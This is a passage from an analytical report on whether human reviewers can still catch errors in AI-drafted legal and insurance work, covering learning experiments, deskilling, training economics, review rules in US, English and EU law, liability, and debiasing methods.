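The best-known evidence for the Minnesota professors' pessimistic prediction comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam on it without help.

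One group of pupils practised with a plain chatbot running on GPT-4. A second group used a tutoring version. The researchers had instructed it to give hints instead of answers, and it had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. A third group had only their books and notes. On the practice problems, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the third group, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher than the third group.

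In the exam, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Many had simply asked the chatbot for the answers. They did not think they had learned less, and their practice scores did not show it either. The tutor group did about as well as the group without AI.

This is strong evidence that the way AI helps can affect learning, because the researchers, not the pupils, chose who got which version. It is less clear which feature of the tutor made the difference. The plain chatbot's answers were right only about half the time, while the tutor had the solutions, so its users received help that was more accurate as well as different in kind. The tutor was also only a partial success, because the pupils' huge improvement during practice brought no measurable benefit once they worked on their own.

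### Programmers with a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning something for work. Fifty-two programmers, most of them early in their careers, had to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The research comes from Anthropic, which sells AI systems that write code and had no commercial reason to want the result.

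The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes, which is presumably how they learned to recognise them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways. Those who let it write or repair the code mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the code, scored 65% or more. Only a few people used each approach, and they chose their own. Curious programmers may ask better questions and also learn more, so the study can't show that those who delegated would have scored as well if they had used the assistant differently.

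The loss in fault-finding is a bad sign for people who will later review AI output. A claims handler who has never had an estimate sent back because it was wrong may be as poor at spotting a bad one as these programmers were at spotting a bug. But the two jobs are rather different, and nobody has run the experiment with estimates.

### Why the law students escaped the harm

The most obvious difference is that the Minnesota students were told to read the sources and question the tool's answer, while the Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot had no such instructions. The better-scoring programmers did much the same as the Minnesota students by choice. Cline writes that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft, but the Minnesota result is evidence against that claim when the learner also reads the draft's sources.

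The time people spent fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The law students worked nearly as long with AI as without it. So did the programmers, but they still learned less, so spending nearly as much time on the work doesn't ensure that people learn as much. Learning also depends on how they use that time, and some of the programmers spent a good part of theirs writing requests to the assistant.

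The trials also tested different kinds of learning. The pupils and programmers were learning a new skill, which they then had to use or explain alone. The law students had already spent at least a year learning to read judgments and build an argument. They used AI to learn one new rule and applied it with skills they already had. A trainee claims handler is more like the pupils, because she does not yet know how to assess damage.

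Schwarcz seems to agree. He still bans AI for his first-year students because he thinks they have to learn to question an answer before they can use AI well. He calls the long-term effect on skill the bigger risk and says that nobody has data on it. He points out that a three-hour experiment can't show what years of use would do.

The five supplied sources also contained everything relevant, so the students never had to look for a ruling that the tool had left out, which is the task that matters most for the manufacturer's opinion. A junior could do well on all four tasks without knowing how to search for an omission. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* acknowledges that the tasks were more structured than many real assignments, and that practising lawyers might respond differently.

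No comparable trial seems to exist for insurance. Researchers could run one with closed claims. For a month, some new handlers would write their own estimates while others corrected AI estimates, and then both groups would take a test without help.

### What senior lawyers and judges think

Lawyers who supervise juniors are more worried than the Minnesota result would suggest. LexisNexis surveyed 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland in December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 72% were concerned that juniors who use AI will struggle to develop legal reasoning and argument, and 69% worried that new lawyers lack the skills to check sources. Only 2% thought AI mainly strengthens learning.

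These are opinions, and LexisNexis has a commercial interest in them. Its report recommends that juniors treat AI as a "thinking partner" and mentions several times that its own tool links answers to sources, so concern about juniors who can't check sources could help sell that tool. The respondents may still be right, since many of them see juniors' work every week. But they learned by the old methods, and people tend to favor the way they were trained.

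Associates were slightly more likely than legal leaders to be concerned about becoming too reliant on AI (51% against 45%). But a junior's own confidence or anxiety is a poor guide to what she can do, since the Turkish pupils who learned less did not realise it.

The consultancy Positive Group and its partners, including a Harvard Business School professor, interviewed 16 senior leaders of large commercial law firms. Legal Cheek reports that the researchers were less concerned about the lost volume of work than about firms pushing juniors into higher-level tasks too early. One participant saw less need for juniors to "interrogate sources". The researchers do not claim that any firm has found a solution. They conclude that good leadership makes the difference, but a leadership consultancy was always likely to conclude that, and 16 leaders can't represent the profession.

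That worry about early promotion also applies to the common reassurance that juniors will move to more advanced work. Sundaresh Menon, Singapore's Chief Justice, said in April 2026 that juniors might move to more technical and strategic work, according to The Straits Times' *Leadership key to helping young lawyers face challenges of AI, work pressures* (2026). He also asked how they would acquire the instincts that reading, research and drafting used to give them. A trainee who sits in on a negotiation in her first month may not understand why one side has conceded something if she has never read a contract closely.

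Lord Sales warned that people may gradually lose the ability to tell whether a machine is wrong, which he considers more dangerous than the wrong answer. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, was more hopeful, telling law teachers that it would be hard to train lawyers in analysis when AI does the groundwork, but that they would find solutions (Legal Cheek's *Aspiring lawyers will still need to cover core law modules* (2026)). Both are experienced observers of advocates, but neither cited a measurement of young lawyers' skill.

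On 29 September 2026, a federal judge in New York warned in a court order that relying too much on AI may stunt young lawyers' development and harm clients, according to Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), a law firm's commentary. The case, *Hill v. Foundation Media*, was a copyright suit that a man without a lawyer had brought and lost. Judge Arun Subramanian had asked the winning side's lead lawyer whether unchecked AI use explained some suspect quotations and a citation in a brief. He called the episode a "wakeup call" but imposed no sanction, and said he hoped the lawyer mainly responsible would not be punished.

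He suggested that firms consider having a person write the first draft, and he cautioned clients against demanding AI-written briefs merely to save money. Duane Morris stresses that his remarks on training are advisory and don't create a rule. The judge was also reasoning from one flawed brief, without evidence of how the lawyer who wrote it had learned the job. Still, in cautioning clients he raised the point that someone has to pay for a slower draft, which most of the warnings leave out.

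### Who pays for a beginner's mistakes

For a long time, clients paid for much of a young lawyer's training without seeing it as training. A junior spent twelve hours on research that a specialist could have done in four, the firm charged for most of the twelve, and she learned the field. If AI produces the research in minutes, the client won't pay for her twelve hours, and the firm has to pay for her training itself.

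An invented example shows why a firm might refuse to train juniors. Suppose that a junior costs $200,000 a year in salary and supervision, and that clients used to pay $200,000 a year for her work, so training her cost the firm nothing. Now clients pay only $120,000, so three years of training cost the firm $240,000. Once she is a good senior lawyer, she will bring in $500,000 more than she is paid, whichever firm employs her. If there is a 40% chance that she stays, the firm that trained her can expect to get back $200,000, $40,000 less than it spent.

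The profession as a whole would gain $260,000 from training her, but most of that gain may go to a competitor. Each firm does better by hiring seniors whom others have trained, but if every firm does this, there will be none to hire. An insurer faces the same choice with an underwriter, who can take her knowledge of bakeries to a rival.

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer to this problem in *Human Capital* (1964). He argued that workers can take widely useful skills to other employers, so they should be willing to pay for them by accepting lower wages while they learn. In the example, the junior would have to accept $80,000 a year less. Many law graduates have student debts and couldn't afford that, and beginners can hardly judge whether a firm's training is worth the lower pay. Employers also keep some of the benefit of training when a lawyer's knowledge of particular clients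 makes her more valuable to them than to other employers. At these figures, a firm that kept 60% of its juniors would profit from training them, because it would spend $240,000 and could expect $300,000 back.

Firms appear to be making this calculation. An anonymous advocate in Daily Maverick's South African report *AI is shifting the landscape for legal graduates trying to learn* (2026) said that cost-conscious firms are unsure whether investing in people will bring the return it used to. Schwarcz says more bluntly that many law firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development. These are two people's impressions, but the incentive would exist even if most partners cared a great deal.

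The opposing view is that cheaper legal work will create more demand for it. In *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work*, published on Mondaq, a law firm leader compares legal work to coal, for which demand grew when steam engines became more efficient. He says that his firm used AI to cut the expected cost of one project by roughly 70%, and that the client, which had rejected the project over the price, then went ahead. More projects could mean more jobs for juniors. But this project became affordable because AI did the routine part, so a junior who worked on it may have had less practice at routine work than her predecessors, even if she was busy.

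### What the hiring figures show so far

If firms were already training far fewer people, entry-level hiring should have fallen, but the available figures for lawyers don't clearly show this. Daily Maverick reports that the employment rate of Americans who graduated from law school in 2025 was the second highest ever. However, the class was smaller than usual, and a larger one would have had weaker results. When a class is smaller, the rate can rise even if fewer graduates find work. For example, if 900 of 1,000 graduates find work one year and 828 of 900 do the next, the rate rises from 90% to 92%.

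The figure also reflects earlier hiring decisions. Large American firms usually choose recruits about two years before they start, so many members of the class of 2025 got their offers when AI tools were much weaker. Any effect of the tools firms bought in 2026 would appear mainly in later classes.

Reports conflict on whether AI is reducing graduate recruitment at British law firms. Legal Cheek (2025) attributed a fall in corporate law hiring largely to the growth of apprenticeships, in which school-leavers train as solicitors while they work, and concluded that AI did not yet seem to be a factor. If apprentices have replaced graduates, the number of people learning the job may hardly have changed. However, *AI искове, AI съдия*, a Bulgarian news report on Lord Sales's speech, states that many leading British firms are reducing graduate recruitment because of AI. Settling the question would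 require counting graduates and apprentices together at each firm and knowing what else had changed.

Retha Beerman of the South African firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr told Daily Maverick that AI had not reduced hiring at her firm, and she attributed a general decline in junior recruitment in Britain to economic factors. She also mentioned companies that give entry-level work to their own legal staff and go to outside firms only for harder advice. AI may be helping those companies do this, which would reduce junior jobs at law firms even if no firm had replaced a junior with software.

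No published count seems to show whether AI has changed the number of trainee insurance underwriters or claims handlers. Total employment figures would not show this, because an insurer could stop recruiting beginners and still keep the same number of claims staff for years by retaining experienced people.

A shortage of reviewers would show up very late, even in good hiring data. If firms halved their intake in 2027, the number of lawyers with ten years' experience would not begin to fall until 2037. Lord Sales similarly said that a firm that cuts its expensive junior work may look more productive this year while failing to develop its own people over the next ten. Higher pay for scarce seniors would eventually make training worthwhile again, but the first people trained would need another decade to become senior.

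## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Some rules only require a person to sign the document or take part in the decision, while others require someone who is able to judge it. A claims handler who has never assessed a loss herself can satisfy the first kind of rule by clicking "approve". A firm that loses its skilled reviewers can therefore go on complying with such a rule for as long as it has people who can sign. Under a rule that requires competence, the firm would be in breach, although someone would still have to detect it.

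### American lawyers and proportionate checking

The American Bar Association writes model rules that most states have used as the basis for their own. In July 2024 it issued Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics guidance on generative AI. The opinion advises lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and to check its output as much as the tool and the task require. This is advice, so a lawyer's state bar and courts decide whether she has broken a duty. But the opinion is based on the duty of competence, which covers a lawyer's knowledge and skill as well as her diligence, so in principle it calls for a reviewer who can detect errors.

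It makes sense for the amount of checking to depend on the task. A lawyer who asks an AI tool for questions to raise at a client meeting can discard the bad ones as she reads, while a brief needs far more checking. The opinion also allows less checking of tools made for legal work, particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives her "a reasonable basis for relying on its results". An article in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong and notes that Mississippi's bar has copied it word for word.

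The objection has force because a lawyer learns from experience only about the errors she would have noticed. In the test by Afane and colleagues, for example, Lexis+ AI made few false claims but missed most of the provisions. A lawyer who opened every statute it listed could have a year of good experience with it without noticing the missing provisions. She would then have a reason to check the listed statutes less closely, but she would have learned nothing about omissions unless she had sometimes repeated the search herself.

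### New York's Part 161

The New York State Unified Court System adopted *Part 161. Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) in March 2026, and it took effect on 1 June. Its policy is that lawyers and litigants may use AI to prepare court papers and need not disclose it. The duty to check is in an appendix, as a model rule that each court may choose to adopt. If a court adopts it, anyone who uses AI must "carefully review the paper" and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing the paper, they certify that they have done this review.

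In a June 2026 notice to lawyers, the New York Unified Court System describes the review as a requirement for all lawyers who use AI, but the text of the order requires less. The difference may be small in practice, because a lawyer who signs a court paper in New York already certifies that it contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous argument. According to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, the committee that proposed the rule said it created no new duty. Gerald Lebovits, a New York judge, writes in the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* that the courts' AI policies largely reflect duties that lawyers and judges already had.

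The model rule's certification requirement is modest. A lawyer could truthfully certify a brief that omits a controlling appeal ruling, because omitting a ruling is not fabrication. Anyone with access to a database can do most of the checking the rule requires. The rule also applies only to papers that somebody files in court or serves on another party, so it does not cover the opinion on the manufacturer's supply contract.

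Some American courts require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule in the Northern District of Texas under which a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page. The disclosure gives the judge a reason to read the brief closely, but it doesn't show whether the lawyer was able to check it closely.

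### Ayinde and the duties of supervisors

England has a broader duty, which comes from the High Court's decision in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The court dealt with two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions in a housing claim. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI tools. The court received 45 citations in that case, 18 of them to nonexistent cases.

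The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official database of legislation, before using them. The duty covers advice to clients as well as court documents, so it would apply to the manufacturer's opinion. It also applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI. The judges compared the duty with a lawyer's responsibility when relying on a trainee's work.

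The court also said that managing partners and heads of chambers, the offices that barristers share, must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and complies with these duties. In future cases of this kind, the court will ask whether they did.

The court also raised the question of whether lawyers who know they must check are able to do it well. The trainee barrister said that nobody had checked any of her written work during her second six months, but her chambers disputed that she had lacked supervision. The judges asked the barristers' regulator to examine her supervision, how others had allocated work to her, and whether she was competent to work at that level. They asked the solicitors' regulator to examine what the solicitor who instructed her had done to satisfy himself of her competence. They cleared a paralegal who had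 referred everything to her supervisor or to the trainee.

These referrals come closer than New York's rule to addressing whether a firm has assigned a capable person to the work. However, they were questions for regulators to investigate, and someone without expertise could have caught the errors behind them by looking up the five cases.

The judgment also quotes guidance for English judges, which says that AI tools are a poor way to find new information the user cannot verify independently, but may help as a reminder of material "you would recognise as correct". This is sound advice for a judge who has known the field for twenty years, but a junior lawyer who has never read the leading cases could not recognise a correct answer and would have to do the research some other way.

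Lower courts have applied the ruling to ordinary cases. *Artificial intelligence in litigation practice post Ayinde and Mazur*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes an October 2025 case in Birmingham in which a judge made a firm pay costs after fictitious authorities appeared in a witness statement. He objected that supervision was inadequate and that nobody had verified what the AI feature in the firm's software produced, but he did not object to the feature itself.

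English lawyers also have to tell the court about cases and statutes that are likely to affect the outcome, but only those they are aware of. The ABA's model rules similarly require a lawyer to disclose controlling authority against her client only if she knows about it. A lawyer who misses a ruling because she can no longer find it therefore doesn't breach these duties. Her client would have to rely on the general duty of competence or sue for negligence.

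A 2026 proposal goes further than *Ayinde* for witness statements prepared for trial. It appears in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* explains that lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare these statements. For most documents, including statements of case and written arguments, naming the lawyer who takes professional responsibility would be enough. The proposal is not binding. The consultation on it ran from 17 February to 14 April 2026, according to the Civil Justice Council's *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026).

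### Medical denials

The most specific demands on insurance reviewers come from American state laws on health coverage. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may make that decision. The reviewer must also consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

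The statute covers both the reviewer's knowledge and the information she has. If a medical director denied a blood test without access to the patient's records, as former Cigna employees described, her medical licence would not make the denial lawful under this statute. The tool must not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients, and the insurer must periodically review the tool's performance. The law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require the insurer to measure how many of the tool's errors its doctors catch.

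Other states have chosen different wording:

- **Texas**, since September 2025, has barred those who review medical necessity from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". They may still use AI for administrative support and to detect fraud.
- **Maryland**, since October 2025, has had a law much like California's, under which insurers must review how their tools perform at least every quarter.
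- **Arizona**, since July 2026, has required a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and to exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Arizona's wording addresses both batch denials and automation bias, but it is much easier to enforce against batch denials. If a doctor signed 60,000 denials in a month, a regulator can infer from the records that she did not review them individually. But if she spent five minutes on a file and agreed with the system, nobody can tell from the file whether her judgment was independent.

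These laws also have large gaps. They restrict only denials, so an insurer can let software approve requests with no human involved. This helps patients unless the treatment is unsuitable. State laws of this kind generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans, the kind at issue in the nH Predict case, because federal law governs those. The federal rules do require a physician or other professional with expertise in the relevant field to review a medical-necessity denial. None of these laws covers claims for property damage, such as the baker's kitchen or a dented car.

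### Rules for the rest of insurance

The main document on AI in US property and motor insurance is a model bulletin that the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, adopted in December 2023. About half the states have since issued it to their insurers. It covers underwriting, pricing and claims. In it, regulators ask each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems, including staff training and supervision. Insurers must still comply with existing law, such as the rules against unfair claims practices.

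The bulletin lets an insurer adjust its controls to the risk to consumers, and one of the factors is how far humans take part in the final decision. An insurer could therefore treat its claims system as less risky because a handler approves each estimate. But if the handler approves nearly every estimate, the risk to consumers is almost the same as if the system had paid the claims by itself. The bulletin doesn't require the insurer to check whether this is happening.

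EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. These include systems for most claims handling and for pricing motor and property insurance. EIOPA expects insurers to provide human oversight in proportion to the risk and to train the staff responsible for that oversight. The opinion creates no new legal duties, but a supervisor can use it when deciding whether an insurer runs its business properly.

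The AI Act makes firmer demands on high-risk systems. The table shows how few of the decisions described here that category covers.

| Decision made with AI | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Assessing or pricing the risk of one person's life or health insurance | Yes, with duties from December 2027 |
| Pricing fire insurance for a bakery | No |
| Pricing motor insurance | No |
| Deciding a private insurance claim | Not under the insurance entry |
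| Drafting a law firm's opinion for a client | No |

The Act has an entry for AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but that entry doesn't cover a law firm's own research tools. For insurance claims, EU data protection law fills part of the gap. If an insurer rejects a claim with no human involvement, the customer can generally ask for a person to review it.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employee who risks discipline for disagreeing with a projection, as naviHealth's staff allegedly did, lacks practical authority even if she understands the case well.

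Article 14 covers the system's design and applies to its provider, the company that develops it. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

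They see a mismatch in the Act, which places the duty concerning awareness of automation bias on the provider, although the employer controls many of the causes. They also doubt that this duty would be easy to enforce, because proving that a reviewer was biased often requires knowing the right decision. An underwriter's premium, for example, has no right answer to compare it with.

Awareness is a weak remedy in any case. Even after 20 hours of AI training, the physicians in the Pakistani trial did much worse with faulty advice. While legislators were preparing the Act, the European Parliament gave a fuller warning, quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, that people who trust AI over their own judgement miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The explanatory part of the final Act no longer contains that passage.

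Articles 14 and 26 together describe a reviewer who knows the work, understands the tool and can overrule it, which is the kind of reviewer the argument for human oversight depends on. An insurer would struggle to claim compliance if it gave the job to a beginner who could only click "approve". But it could comply without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch, because neither article sets a detection rate.

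### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm even when everyone complies. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies call for, and that by relying on this oversight anyway, the policies make it easier to adopt faulty systems. An agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the software vendor can let the reviewer take the blame.

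Cigna defended PxDx by saying that doctors operated the system, which resembles this pattern. The judge rejected that defence, so a human's involvement does not always satisfy a court. But patients had to sue to get that ruling, which most people will not do over a $350 bill.

Green's word "unable" is arguably too strong. The Los Angeles law students who checked debt cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, probably helped by direct links to the evidence. Green's survey also concerned government, and much of his evidence came from experiments with risk scores and other predictions, which a person can't check against a file. His claim holds better for the baker's premium or the missing appeal ruling than for a false quotation. A reasonable conclusion is that the law should require human review where people can do it, and should not count it as a safeguard elsewhere.

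Another reply to Green is that even a poor reviewer has some value. She can be questioned, she may catch the absurd cases, and she could lose her licence. If California dropped its requirement, a patient would have no guarantee that anyone had considered her medical history. That is true, but Green does not propose removing the reviewer and keeping the system. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the system. An insurer would similarly have to show a regulator how often its handlers catch wrong estimates before it could cite their review as a control. This would cost money, and the burden would be greatest for small insurers. It would also reveal the cases in which nobody can check the output properly.

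### Williams's objection to New York's rules

Williams makes a related criticism of New York, where he works for the state courts. He read the state's court rules, bar association reports and training materials on AI, and found repeated calls for evidence on how often legal AI tools fail. Because little of that evidence exists, the institutions instead require procedures such as policies, training courses and careful review. A state bar committee acknowledged that independent benchmarks were unavailable but still told lawyers to vet tools for reliability. Another bar report advised legal aid organisations to measure their own error rates, though they have less money and expertise to do so than almost anyone else in the system.

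On his account, a lawyer told to review carefully has to guess where to spend her time. She might spend two hours confirming quotations from a tool that hardly ever misquotes, and no time checking the jurisdictions it tends to confuse. Her certificate would still be truthful, because in signing it she takes responsibility for the filing but doesn't claim that she had good reason to rely on the tool. The court system's approval of a tool for its own staff is similarly limited. It means that the product is technologically safe, but not that it suits a particular task.

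He gives the example of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case from June 2026. The law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway. The case shows that a policy can fail, but it isn't evidence that policies do no good, since nobody counts the lawyers who checked a citation because their firm's policy required it.

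The New York committee's reasoning suggests the reply that a lawyer has always had to take responsibility for what she signs, whoever or whatever drafted it, and a court can enforce that duty without knowing any tool's error rate. If she can be penalized for a tool's mistakes, she has a reason to find out where it fails. A general rule also wouldn't need updating for each new model, as a list of error rates would.

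This reply works well for invented citations, because opponents and judges find them and the lawyer faces the consequences. Williams accepts that citation checking is a defined task for which adequate software exists. The reply works badly for omissions, because if nobody discovers the missing ruling, the lawyer faces no consequences and has no reason to check how often her tool omits rulings. His criticism is therefore strongest for omissions, which also take the most skill to catch.

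He wants computing researchers and lawyers to build the missing evidence together, and does not argue for lighter duties. The two groups did this for the software that sorts documents in large lawsuits, which courts have accepted for over a decade. Opinions and briefs are harder to measure, so similar evidence for them could take years. Courts have to require something until then, and Lebovits concludes, as Williams reports, that the only evidence now available to them is records of the process, such as draft histories and prompt logs.

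### Who pays for a missed error

Suppose the partner signs the opinion with the appeal ruling missing, and the manufacturer leaves the contract and is ordered to pay the supplier $200,000. To recover this money from the law firm, the manufacturer must prove the elements of legal malpractice, which Restrepo and colleagues list as a breach of duty, causation and damages. It must show that a reasonably careful lawyer would have found the ruling, that it would have stayed in the contract if it had known about the ruling, and how much the mistake cost.

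If a careful lawyer could also have missed the ruling, there is no breach, and the manufacturer, as the client, bears the loss. A breach is much easier to prove when the advice cites an invented case, but the citation may cause no loss if the advice was right anyway. So the client is most likely to bear the loss when the error is an omission that was hard to find.

Courts judge a lawyer's care partly by what other lawyers do. If most firms stopped searching for omissions, a firm that had skipped the search could argue that it had followed normal practice, though courts don't always accept that argument. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), solicitors had followed a nearly universal practice in Hong Kong when they handed over a client's money, and the Privy Council in London found them negligent because the risk was obvious and avoidable. A court could take the same view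 of unchecked AI research. But it would need an expert witness to explain what a proper search would have found, and that witness would have to come from the same shrinking group of skilled people.

Sir Geoffrey Vos (2024), in *Damned if you do and damned if you don’t*, expects claims against professionals who misuse AI and against those who fail to use it when a careful colleague would have. He asks how a court could decide that relying on a tool that is 99% accurate is careful while relying on one that is 95% accurate is not. He also expects that machines will produce work that is hard, expensive or even impossible for humans to check. Professionals could not then fulfil a duty to check the work personally, and the dispute would be about whether they had good reason to trust the tool, which would again require the evidence that is missing now.

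The client will usually claim against the firm rather than the individual who signed, because the firm has the contract, the money and the insurance. The individual faces consequences that are hardest to pass on, such as a disciplinary record. Courts sometimes divide the cost, as in *Ayinde*, where the first judge ordered the trainee barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The software supplier seldom appears in these cases. Restrepo and colleagues think claims against suppliers may become viable, but their example is a New York ruling about a social media company's algorithm, and courts have no settled doctrine for legal research tools.

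An underwriter or claims handler almost never pays for a missed error herself. Her employer loses money if she overpays a claim, and the customer loses money if she underpays it and the customer doesn't notice. Many American states let customers seek more than the amount owed if the insurer handled their claim in bad faith. An insurer that told handlers to approve estimates unread would be more exposed to a bad-faith claim than one whose handler made an honest mistake.

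Professional indemnity insurance, called malpractice insurance in the United States, pays when a client has a valid claim against the firm. In England, solicitors' firms must carry it, and the regulator's minimum terms allow only a short list of exclusions. AI use has not been one of them, so the insurer generally has to pay for a negligent AI-assisted opinion, up to the compulsory limit. It can respond only by adjusting its prices and choosing which firms to cover. CMS advises firms to have a plan for notifying their insurer if they discover they have filed defective material.

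Most American states do not require lawyers to have this insurance, and insurers have more freedom over the wording. Many policies cover negligent legal services without mentioning AI, and that cover probably extends to a badly checked AI draft. Policies typically exclude fines and court sanctions, so a lawyer fined for fake citations pays the fine herself. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a clause excluding "any actual or alleged use" of AI from several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. A law firm with such a clause in its policy could lose cover for the whole opinion because a junior had used an AI tool for the first draft. The manufacturer would then depend on the firm's own assets for compensation. There seems to be no public count of how many law firms have accepted a clause like this.

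Verisk has also written standard exclusions for generative AI, available to insurers since January 2026. But these exclusions are for general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage and usually already exclude professional advice.

Insurers have also begun to ask about AI when a firm applies for cover, including which tools it uses, whether it has a written policy and whether a lawyer verifies the output. A firm can truthfully answer yes to the last two even if its reviewers catch only three errors in ten. But if an American firm states that a lawyer verifies all AI output and this is false, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy after an error comes to light, and the firm would have to pay the client itself.

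## Ways to keep reviewers able to check

Making sure reviewers catch errors is mostly up to the firm or insurer that employs them. The employer can change how reviewers handle each file, which mainly helps those who have the skill but fail to apply it. It can also give reviewers practice over the years, which helps those who are losing the skill or never had it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

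A claims handler could list the damaged parts and write down a rough repair cost before seeing the AI estimate. A partner could note her tentative answer and the rulings she expects to see before she opens the draft opinion. Each could then compare her own view with the system's, which should reduce anchoring and automation bias.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge more accurately if they decide before seeing an AI's assessment. In the study, 150 laypeople in Spain judged defendants in three mock criminal cases from witness statements. In the last case, the AI assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment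 and had to confirm or change their judgment. At that point, only 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the assessment first, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

So judging first improved people's own judgment, but many abandoned it when the system disagreed. An insurer that uses this method should therefore record the handler's figure and have someone look again whenever it differs greatly from the system's. It shouldn't automatically prefer the handler's figure, because the system may be right. In the two cases where the AI assessment was correct, 63.2% of the people who saw it first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged unaided.

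People seem more likely to abandon their first view when they are less confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people who answered before seeing a different answer from an AI system. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. A junior who is right but unsure may therefore switch to the AI's wrong answer.

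Experts can also be too stubborn. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a handful of physicians corrected only 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing an AI system's suggestions. When pathologists in *iSight* (2026) disagreed with an AI system about the label for a tissue image, they kept their own label 63% to 71% of the time, though these figures don't show how often they were right.

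The method's main drawback is that it takes time, and it can do harm when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about a company's proposal to a polluted town and asked for an essay with a reasoned decision. With ten minutes, people given GPT-4o only for the last third of the time scored 1.86 points on average, against 3.80 for people given it only for the first third. With thirty minutes, the people given it late scored higher, at 5.77 against 4.51. The difference at thirty minutes could be due to chance, but it was statistically clear that the overall effect of when people had GPT-4o depended on how much time they had. People with thirty minutes and no AI also remembered more of the documents than people who had it throughout.

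In the earlier example, AI saved one hour on a six-hour opinion. Spending half an hour noting the expected answer and rulings would use half that saving. A full first draft by a person, which the judge in *Hill* suggested, would use all of it. The partner should also keep her note out of the AI tool because the note could steer the tool's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports this effect in medicine.

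### Quotations, flags and prompts

An AI tool can link each statement to a highlighted passage in the source. This mainly addresses complacency, because a reviewer is more likely to check if checking takes seconds. It may also reduce automation bias by showing her contrary evidence. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which models made fewer unsupported claims when they picked out the evidence before writing than when they wrote the answer and citations together.

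The best evidence in law is the debt-case trial, in which students with quotations were faster and more accurate, though the trial did not include a version without quotations. Five other studies, with 731 participants in all, help explain when such features work. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out alone. A link to the surveyor's sentence about sprinklers meets that condition, but no link can reveal a missing appeal ruling. The tool also costs money, and a page full of working links can make an incomplete draft look complete.

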